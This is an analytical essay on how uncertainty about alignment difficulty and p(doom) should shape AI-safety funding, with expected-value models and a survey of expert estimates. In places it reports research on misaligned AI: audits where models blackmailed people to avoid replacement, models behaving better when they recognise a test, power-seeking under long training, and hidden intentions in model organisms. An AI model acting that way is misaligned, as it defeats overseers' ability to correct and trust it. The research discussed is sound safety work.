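Sagan thought humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues like prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. For instance, some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population. Uniting all countries under one government would give it at most 20 times as many people to protect as the governments of those large countries have now, and so at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. A more patient government would help too, but voters might reject one that was much more patient than they are.

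Thorstad finds an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more convincing. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from extinction, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero if safety spending is effective enough.

But the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while pessimists mainly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a technology that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety. Thorstad doubts this because every country would like the others to pay, and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't born yet.

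Space settlement may do little to lower the risk in later centuries. It would help most with natural disasters, since one disaster is unlikely to strike several planets at once, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all existential risks together. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a misaligned AI could take over the Earth and then fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars.

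Thorstad's critics reply that high risk can't be normal. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of even 1% per century. So if the risk is 20% now, something recent must have raised it, and it could plausibly fall again. But this doesn't show that it will fall soon. If powerful technology raised the risk and keeps getting more powerful, the risk could easily stay high or go higher.

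Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the 2022 version of his paper, but in the later version he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

### Could aligned AI end the danger?

Thorstad mentions the argument that matters most for alignment only in a footnote. Advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. So even if all of Thorstad's objections succeed, a funder of alignment work still has to decide whether aligned AI would make later centuries safe.

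*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, gives several reasons to think extinction risk might fall in later centuries. It borrows Cotton-Barratt's distinction between "state risks", which last as long as people are exposed to them, and "transition risks", which people face only while something is changing. Asteroids are a state risk. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, because people who get through it safely may not have to do so again. If so, the model's constant risk would misrepresent p(doom), because it makes humanity face the same transition every century.

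The critique also notes that superintelligence may be impossible. If so, it is impossible in every century, and humanity doesn't need to be lucky again in each one to avoid the risk from it. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might also remove other existential risks. The post gives a 5% or 10% chance that this or some other development will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement but was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low.

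In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) examines what would have to be true for aligned AI to give humanity a long and extremely valuable future. The AI would need to be able to remove other existential risks, including volcanoes, engineered diseases and wars between great powers. It would also have to stop anyone from building a misaligned rival, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall under the control of people who want to use it for harm. Finally, there would have to be no dangers that both people and AI had failed to foresee.

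Each of these could fail even if researchers solve alignment. An AI might be able to prevent engineered pandemics only through surveillance that people would refuse to accept. Developers might also have to make an AI less capable to keep it aligned, leaving it less able to deal with other problems. And a successful AI might speed up research into other dangerous technologies, so that the risk rises after the transition instead of falling.

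Bernard lists 18 premises and thinks it reasonable to give the whole story a low credence, perhaps below 1%. If the premises were independent and each had a 77% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 are true would be about 1%. But Bernard calls the premises placeholders, declines to put a probability on any of them, and accepts that the argument might not need them all. They also aren't independent, since an AI that could prevent every pandemic would probably be good at stopping rival AI systems.

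Many of the premises, including claims about animal welfare, digital minds, aliens and the ethics of creating new people, affect how valuable a long future would be but have no bearing on the peak at 50%. The peak requires only that survival isn't worth less in worlds where alignment is harder. Someone could accept Bernard's doubts about an overwhelmingly valuable future and still think that alignment work does the most good when success and failure are about equally likely.

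### A small chance of lasting safety

Even a low credence in the time of perils, the view that risk is high now but will fall later, can account for most of the expected value of surviving this century. If later risk will be 20% per century, survival is worth five centuries, and if it will be 0.1%, survival is worth 1,000. Someone who gives the safer future a 5% chance should value survival at about 55 centuries, eleven times as much as someone who rules it out.

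People who use a single average risk miss this. The probability-weighted average of the two risks is about 19%, and a constant 19% risk makes survival worth only a little over five centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the same point about the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity has a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this figure was at least ten times too high. If both estimates seem equally plausible, Ng's matters more for the distant future, because at Stern's rate humanity would almost certainly be extinct by then.

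Survival would also be evidence about which estimate is right, so the expected risk can fall even if the true risk never changes. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. After humanity has survived ten centuries, the chance that it is 0.1% has risen to 90%, and the expected risk for the next century has fallen from 10% to about 2%.

A small credence in lasting safety also brings back most of the peak. Suppose a person gives a probability q to a future where the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise expects every later century to be as risky as this one. Extra work is then worth

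k·v(1−r)·(q·r/0.001 + 1−q)

There is no peak when q is zero, but one appears once q reaches about 0.1%. Extra work is worth most at a risk of 45% when q is 1%, and at a risk of 49% when q is 5%. But at a risk of 50%, if q is 1%, more than four-fifths of the work's value comes from that 1%. Bernard warns that decisions made this way may rest on probabilities so small that acting on them seems fanatical.

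The calculation also assumes that q is the same whether alignment is easy or hard. A funder might instead give equal probability to two kinds of world: a fragile one, where the risk is 50% in this century and every later one, and a robust one, where it is 1% this century and 0.1% in each century afterwards. A 1% increase in the odds of survival is worth 0.5% of a century in the fragile world and 9.9% in the robust one, an average of about 5%. Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of survival would give 65%, which is the same mistake as with the mastermind's two puzzles.

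On those figures, 95% of the project's value comes from the easy world, where doom is only 1% likely. The funder should therefore mainly choose projects that help in that world, even though the overall p(doom) of about 25% looks moderate.

The expected value of survival might even be infinite. Muñoz Morán proves that it is finite in an endless universe if risk settles at some level above zero and value grows in any of the ways considered in Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* The report therefore concludes that a minuscule credence in any one of its 20 scenarios can't overwhelm all the others. A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* points out that the expected value can still be infinite if nobody knows the lowest level that the risk will reach. For example, if every long-run risk between zero and 100% is equally likely, the average of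 v/r is infinite, even though v/r is finite for any particular risk above zero.

A limit on how long the universe can support life would remove this infinity. Without a limit, a funder couldn't use expected value to choose between a good alignment project and a bad one, since any project that raised the chance of survival at all would have infinite value.

### Other risks in the same century

Solving alignment doesn't help if something else kills everyone first. Suppose AI has probability *a* of causing doom this century, and all other existential risks together have probability *n*. If they are independent, the chance of surviving the century is (1−*a*)(1−*n*). Removing all the AI risk raises that chance by *a*(1−*n*), so the value of removing it is multiplied by 1−*n*, the chance of surviving everything else.

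On most estimates, existential risks from sources other than AI only slightly reduce the value of alignment work. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at about 10% over the next century and the total at one in six, which implies a risk of about 7% from other sources. Alignment work would then be worth 93% of what it would be worth if AI were the only danger. If the other risks came to 50%, it would be worth half as much as if AI were the only danger.

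Other risks lower the value of surviving this century much more if they continue into later ones. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows this with a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophes by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for a million years. Their most optimistic calculation put the cost at 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Thorstad puts it at $250 if the total existential risk is 20% in every century and the spending helps only in this one. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

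Thorstad calls the result a "dialectical flip". People who campaign against one existential risk often emphasise how many others there are, but this weakens their own case unless they also expect those risks to fall. For example, donors who expect a high risk of catastrophic pandemics in the 23rd century have less reason to fund alignment work now.

Suppose Ord's 7% risk from sources other than AI recurs every century and aligned AI does nothing to reduce it. Surviving this century is then worth 13.5 centuries, and cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth about an eighth of a century. If aligned AI instead reduces the later risk to 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth more than nine centuries, about 74 times as much. So a longtermist deciding how much to spend on alignment has good reason to study whether aligned AI would also protect people from other dangers.

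In both cases, extra alignment work is still worth most when the AI risk is 50%, since the other risks are the same whether alignment is easy or hard. But the *total* risk at that point can be much higher than 50%. If AI and everything else each have a 50% chance of destroying humanity this century, the total is 75%. Someone who gives that total may sound too pessimistic for alignment work to be worthwhile, even though their 50% estimate for AI alone is where extra work is worth most.

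Donors who care only about people alive today can ignore most of the argument about later centuries, because few of those people will live that long. People alive today would lose the rest of their lives in an existential catastrophe, however long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Other risks in this century still matter to these donors, because alignment can't give people extra decades of life if a pandemic kills them next year.

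## What present estimates of difficulty imply for spending

Funders must decide how much to give to alignment without knowing how hard it is. Several people who know the field well have recently published estimates of its difficulty, and one of the estimates is in person-years, the unit the threshold model uses.

### An estimate in person-years

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley, who has followed the field since 2009, asks how far work on each landmark on Olah's scale had got after as much effort as people have now put into alignment.

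The estimate for steam engines counts only safety work, because the engines ran fairly well long before they stopped exploding. It comes to 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900, mostly spent inspecting boilers. Rocketry took about 3.5 million person-years up to the end of the Apollo programme. P versus NP has had only 3,000 to 6,000 so far. It belongs at the hard end of the scale because few people are able to work on it, and more money would do little to change that.

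Dearnaley estimates that alignment has received between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of work since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. He asked AI models for most of these figures, and their answers differed. One ChatGPT estimate ran from 12,000 to 26,000, while one from Claude ran from 5,300 to 8,700. He couldn't find a clear reason for the gap, so he used the lowest and highest numbers any model gave.

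| Person-years of work | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: better safety valves, thermodynamics half finished | About 1945: V-2 rockets hit London |
| 10,000 | 1880s: close to done | About 1950: tests of captured V-2s, design of a successor |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: done or nearly done | About 1954: an American missile flies 200 miles |

Very few alignment researchers would say their field is nearly done, so Dearnaley thinks alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety. He also thinks it is further along than rocketry was in 1954, when most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades or generations away. He therefore expects alignment to take less work than Apollo, unless it depends on a conceptual breakthrough that money can't buy. His gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% not counting the laborious detail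 work that AI may soon take over.

If 10,000 person-years are 10% of the job, the whole job takes 100,000. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives a total between 18,000 and 270,000, so even the low end overlaps with the range for steam-engine safety. These totals depend on his guess about how much of the job is finished, which is what optimists and pessimists disagree about.

A commenter objected that a person-year achieves more today than it did in the nineteenth century, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. Dearnaley replied that his 10% already allows for this, since it mainly reflects progress in the last five years. That is a fair defence of the 10%, but the objection still affects the comparison with steam. If a modern person-year is worth three Victorian ones, alignment has had the equivalent of 30,000 Victorian person-years, by which point steam engines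 were reasonably safe. Alignment would then be harder relative to steam than the table suggests.

Dearnaley gives two reasons for doubting that alignment resembles P versus NP. First, in most fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers add precautions until the result is safe enough, and they rarely have to wait for a single discovery. Second, he argues that a simple mechanism can motivate a mind clever enough to understand it. He knows that evolution uses hormones like oxytocin to make him care about his family, and he is happy to go along with it. But he admits that he cares little about spreading his genes, and cites as evidence that he hasn't become a sperm donor. A superintelligent system that went along with its training to the same extent might still not want what its developers wanted.

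### Would a faster-growing field finish in time?

The field has been growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, the total work done in five years will be about two and a half times today's, and on Dearnaley's figures alignment will be 25% finished, or 50% not counting the detail work. At 50% a year, the total would quadruple over the same period, and those figures would rise to 40% and 80%. Dearnaley recommends aiming for the faster growth and also trying to gain more time.

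These figures rest on a gut feeling, and Moorhouse warns against treating one as a measurement. Taken literally, they make the extra growth useless in a threshold model, because doing 80% of the required work does not produce a solution. Suppose instead that the total work required could be anything from the amount already done to a hundred times that, with every doubling equally likely. The median is then ten times the work done so far, which matches Dearnaley's 10%. Under this assumption, faster growth raises the chance of finishing within five years from 20% to 30%.

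Dearnaley thinks the main limit on growth is money, because there are plenty of applicants and people willing to mentor them. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to over 1,220 for summer 2024, apparently without a fall in quality. Applications to MARS, a similar programme, doubled in 2025. But applications only show interest, and new researchers take time to become useful. A funder who expects dangerous AI in two years would get little from training more beginners, but if it is ten years away, training them might achieve more than any project that could start tomorrow.

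### Two views from inside Anthropic

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger describes three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model, and gives the probability he put on each in early 2024:

- Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, might produce a misaligned model by itself. Hubinger thought there was a 5–10% chance that this would be a catastrophic problem.
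- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, might bring out a misaligned persona that the model had learned from its text. He gave this 10–15%.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might teach a model to seek money and power, because they help with almost any long-term goal. He gave this 20–25%.

By late 2025 Hubinger had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because larger models still behaved like predictors. The misaligned personas developers had encountered were easy to catch, since the models often wrote down their bad intentions. He still worried most about the third danger, and developers had hardly begun the kind of training that might cause it.

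So the good news was mainly about the danger he had thought least likely. If the three dangers are independent and his other two estimates stayed the same, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic fell only from 32–43% to 29–39%.

His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful. At one point in 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about misalignment, but in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike says the memo "didn't age well". By then Leike was more optimistic about alignment than ever before, and thought it increasingly looked solvable.

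Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI system tries to get the model to misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people. A second system judges the model's behaviour. On this test, the model that Anthropic released in November 2025 did much better than the ones from May, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Simple changes to the training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being replaced.

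Some of the models could tell they were being tested, which might have made them look better than they were. Anthropic's researchers removed a dataset that was causing much of this awareness, and the resulting model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike therefore thinks most of the improvement is real, at least for Anthropic's models.

Leike and Hubinger agree on most of the facts, including that people will lose the ability to check models by reading what they do. Leike adds that much of 2025 was spent trying to supervise hard tasks with no clear right answer, with little progress. They differ more on how much of the remaining problem people must solve themselves. Leike argues that it would be enough to build a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly, because if people could solve the rest, so could the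 model. Hubinger also wants to automate the research, but expects people to be heavily involved when the hard problems arrive and points out that the automated researcher must itself be aligned.

A commenter on Leike's post also argued that thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas scientists catch each other's errors because different groups make different ones.

This disagreement affects what a funder should pay for. Suppose people do 25,000 researcher-years of alignment work before the deadline, and AI systems add the equivalent of another 225,000. If each doubling of effort is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem, an extra human researcher-year is worth a tenth of what it would be without the AI work. But a project that made the AI work 1% more useful, perhaps by catching its mistakes, would add the equivalent of 2,250 researcher-years. Someone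 who shares Leike's optimism has less reason to fund more of the same research and much more reason to fund ways of checking the AI systems' work.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Later that year, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

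### From a probability to a priority

People sometimes treat p(doom) itself as a measure of priority. In an online debate about preparing for advanced AI, one participant compared someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If both think that preventing a takeover is equally tractable and neglected, the first should consider that work 60 times as important as the second does.

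That is correct if "equally tractable" means that a given effort removes the same share of the risk. Removing a hundredth of the risk lowers a 60% risk by 0.6 percentage points and a 1% risk by 0.01, a ratio of 60. Under the odds formula, the same work instead multiplies both people's odds of survival by the same amount, and the ratio is 0.6 × 0.4 divided by 0.01 × 0.99, or about 24. If the first person's estimate is 99% instead of 60%, the ratio is 99 on the participant's assumption and 1 under the odds formula.

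The table gives the value of each kind of work relative to its value for someone who puts the risk at 1%. The figures for 60% and 90% in the second and last columns come from the debate. The other numbers are illustrative calculations, not taken from any source.

| Chance of takeover | Takeover work, if it removes the same share of the risk | Takeover work, under the odds formula | Work that matters only if there is no takeover |
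|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last column covers projects like stopping a small group from using aligned AI to seize power, which achieve nothing if the AI takes over first. Under the odds formula, an optimist who puts the chance of AI takeover at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 99% value work to prevent takeover equally, but the pessimist values these other projects only 1/99 as much as the optimist does. A very high p(doom) can therefore weaken the case for alignment against malaria nets, which help people before any takeover, and strengthen it against most other ways of improving a future with advanced AI.

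All these ratios assume that the two people differ only in how likely they think a takeover is. But as the table of credences showed, people with the same p(doom) can value extra work very differently.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to buy better estimates through a competition announced in September 2022. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that AI able to do essentially any job as cheaply as a person arrived by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its view of when such AI would arrive.

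The organisers thought it "really possible" that AI was a misguided sideshow, that it deserved even more of their attention, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning which was true could lead them to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. If the fund had $300 million to give, a $1.5 million prize would pay for itself by making those grants half a percent more effective. The fund rewarded only large changes to its views because these would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for its work.

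The odds formula suggests that those consequences would not have matched the sizes of the prizes. Moving from 15% to 35% makes extra alignment work 78% more valuable, while moving from 15% to 75% makes it only 47% more valuable, although the second change would have earned a prize three times as large. For downward moves, the larger prize did go with the larger effect, since the work loses about half its value at 7% and about three-quarters at 3%. A move to 75% might still have deserved the larger prize if it had persuaded the fund to switch from research to campaigning for a halt.

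Commenters complained that the competition left out tractability. A proof that the risk was high but that nobody could do anything about it would have been very useful to the fund, yet it wouldn't have fitted the main prizes. One reader pointed out that alignment work would be a tenth as cost-effective if the risk were 1.5% rather than 15%, or if solving the problem cost ten times as much, and expected the fund's view of the cost to be much easier to change than its view of the risk. Another commenter found it odd to offer so much money for changing one person's mind, since the 15% was Nick Beckstead's personal figure.

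FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely that anyone would receive the prizes. Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes, also aimed at its views on the timing and risks of AI. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

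### How much a society should spend

The economist Charles Jones starts from the value that US government agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, so how much a society should spend depends on how much of the risk its spending can remove.

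In Jones's baseline case, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. If it would eliminate only a fifth, the best budget falls to 7.2%. If it would eliminate four-fifths, the best budget is 12.5%, also lower than the baseline, because that smaller budget would already eliminate 87% of the removable risk.

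In this model, the best budget is therefore largest when spending is moderately effective. This resembles the claim about middling difficulty, but the reason for spending less on easy problems is different. In the model, society can solve an easy problem with little spending of its own, whereas the original claim assumes that somebody else has already paid to solve it.

Jones also gives a rough test for whether to spend anything. Spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and what people would pay to avoid the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

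The headline figure of 15.8% of GDP looks too high, though. Spending that much for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. By Jones's figures, it would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include the reduction in risk from all ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one.

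Counting the whole cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones says that a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, so after this correction the baseline risk of 1% justifies none either. A 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, which is Jones's published answer for 0.5%, and a 10% risk would justify 15.8%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. On those estimates, there is still a case for spending far more than the world does now.

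Nobody knows how much extra spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline case, spending 1% more than the optimal budget lowers the remaining risk by about 0.3%. Transformer quotes Greenblatt as calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try", and his estimates for worlds with more and less political will suggest that effort has a much larger effect. But those worlds differ in more than research funding, so research funding alone may not have the same effect.

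### Backing one difficulty, spreading the money or paying to learn

Funders who are unsure how hard alignment is can fund work suited to the difficulty they think most likely, split their money across work suited to several levels of difficulty, or first pay for research into how hard the problem is.

Suppose a funder has $10 million and thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is of medium difficulty and a 40% chance that it is hard. Work on better oversight methods helps only if alignment is of medium difficulty, and work on a new theory of how AI systems learn helps only if it is hard. When either programme helps, its benefit rises with the square root of its budget, so that $1 million averts 10 microdooms and $4 million averts 20.

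| Plan | Microdooms averted if medium | Microdooms averted if hard | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $10 million on oversight | 31.6 | 0 | 19.0 |
| $7 million on oversight, $3 million on theory | 26.5 | 17.3 | 22.8 |
| $1 million on a study that is always right, then $9 million on the programme it favours | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| $1 million on a study that is right 70% of the time, then the best split of the rest | 25.1 | 20.1 | 23.1 |

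Spreading the money does 20% more good than funding only the programme suited to the most likely difficulty, but only because each programme's first million achieves more than its last. If every million achieved the same, the funder should give everything to one programme. That could be the programme for a less likely case. If theory did twice as much good when alignment is hard as oversight does when alignment is of medium difficulty, theory would be the better choice despite its 40% chance of being useful.

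A small donor's few hundred thousand dollars often barely changes how much good further money would do in a large programme. Such a donor can leave diversification to the field as a whole and fund whatever is most neglected, provided that nobody else would have funded it anyway. A funder who supplies half the field's money can't rely on others in this way, and has a much stronger reason to diversify.

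In this example, a perfect study would be well worth buying, because it would raise the expected total from 22.8 to 30. A study that is right 70% of the time is barely worth its cost to this funder. Making its results public would strengthen the case for it, because other funders could use them too. Dearnaley argues that clear evidence that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program would be a strong reason to increase funding dramatically. He puts Apollo's cost at about $200 billion in current money, which he considers affordable if building superintelligence safely requires it. Clear evidence that alignment was impossible would instead make an enforced pause the only reasonable course.

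Researchers studying how difficult alignment is could begin by asking optimists and pessimists to make predictions that differ about systems that can already be built. Hubinger wants more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them. A team could train one to make money over a long period in a simulated business and check whether it starts to seek power and hide its intentions. If it did, and the usual fixes only taught it to hide its intentions better, that would be evidence for the harder scenarios. Hubinger thinks such evidence is important for persuading the rest of the world to invest.

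A reassuring result would be harder to interpret. The model might not have been capable enough to show the problem, and success at making today's systems polite is weak evidence about systems that people can't check. Some researchers hope to learn how hard alignment is by solving the easier parts first and seeing how fast they progress. This works if the harder parts can be solved by the same kind of work, but not if they all require an idea that nobody has had yet.

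Studying how difficult alignment is also takes time. If a funder has five years and waits two for an answer, researchers may be unable to make up the lost work, even with much more money later. It is usually safer to fund the study alongside the projects that look best now, and to choose projects that both advance alignment and help measure its difficulty. For example, trying to catch a deliberately misaligned model can improve detection methods and show how often they fail.

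### Compared with what?

A funder who finds that extra alignment work is worth only a small fraction of its maximum value still needs to know how large that maximum is and what else the money could fund before deciding whether to pay for it.

In the earlier comparison, $1 million spent on research averted one microdoom, saving 8,000 people in expectation, while the same amount given to a health charity saved 200. Suppose the research has that effect when success is 50% likely. For someone with a p(doom) of 99%, the odds formula reduces the effect to 4% of that, or 320 people, which is still more than the charity saves. The charity is the better choice only if p(doom) is above about 99.4%.

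If the same million averted at most a tenth of a microdoom, it would save 800 people at a p(doom) of 50% and about 32 at 99%. The person whose p(doom) is 50% should still choose the research, but the person at 99% should choose the charity.

Jones's assumptions about effectiveness are far less favourable to research. If the risk is 10% and half of it is removable, spending a year of American GDP, nearly $30 trillion, would remove 2.5 percentage points, or 25,000 microdooms, at an average cost of more than $1 billion each. At that price, $1 million saves about seven people. But Jones is modelling an effort thousands of times larger than today's field of about a thousand people, where the next million dollars could easily achieve much more per dollar than the average in such an effort. Under the odds formula, extra work has the same value whether p(doom) is 20% or 80%, so a funder's estimate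 of how much more the next million would achieve affects the decision at least as much as which of those probabilities is right.

The best alternative to alignment research may also be another way of reducing the same risk. Suppose a campaign to slow AI development would avert 0.1 microdooms per million dollars, whether alignment is moderately hard or nearly hopeless. If research averts one microdoom for the same money when p(doom) is 50%, it is ten times as effective as the campaign. When p(doom) is 99%, the research averts only 0.04 microdooms and the campaign is two and a half times as effective, though the research would still save more people than the health charity.
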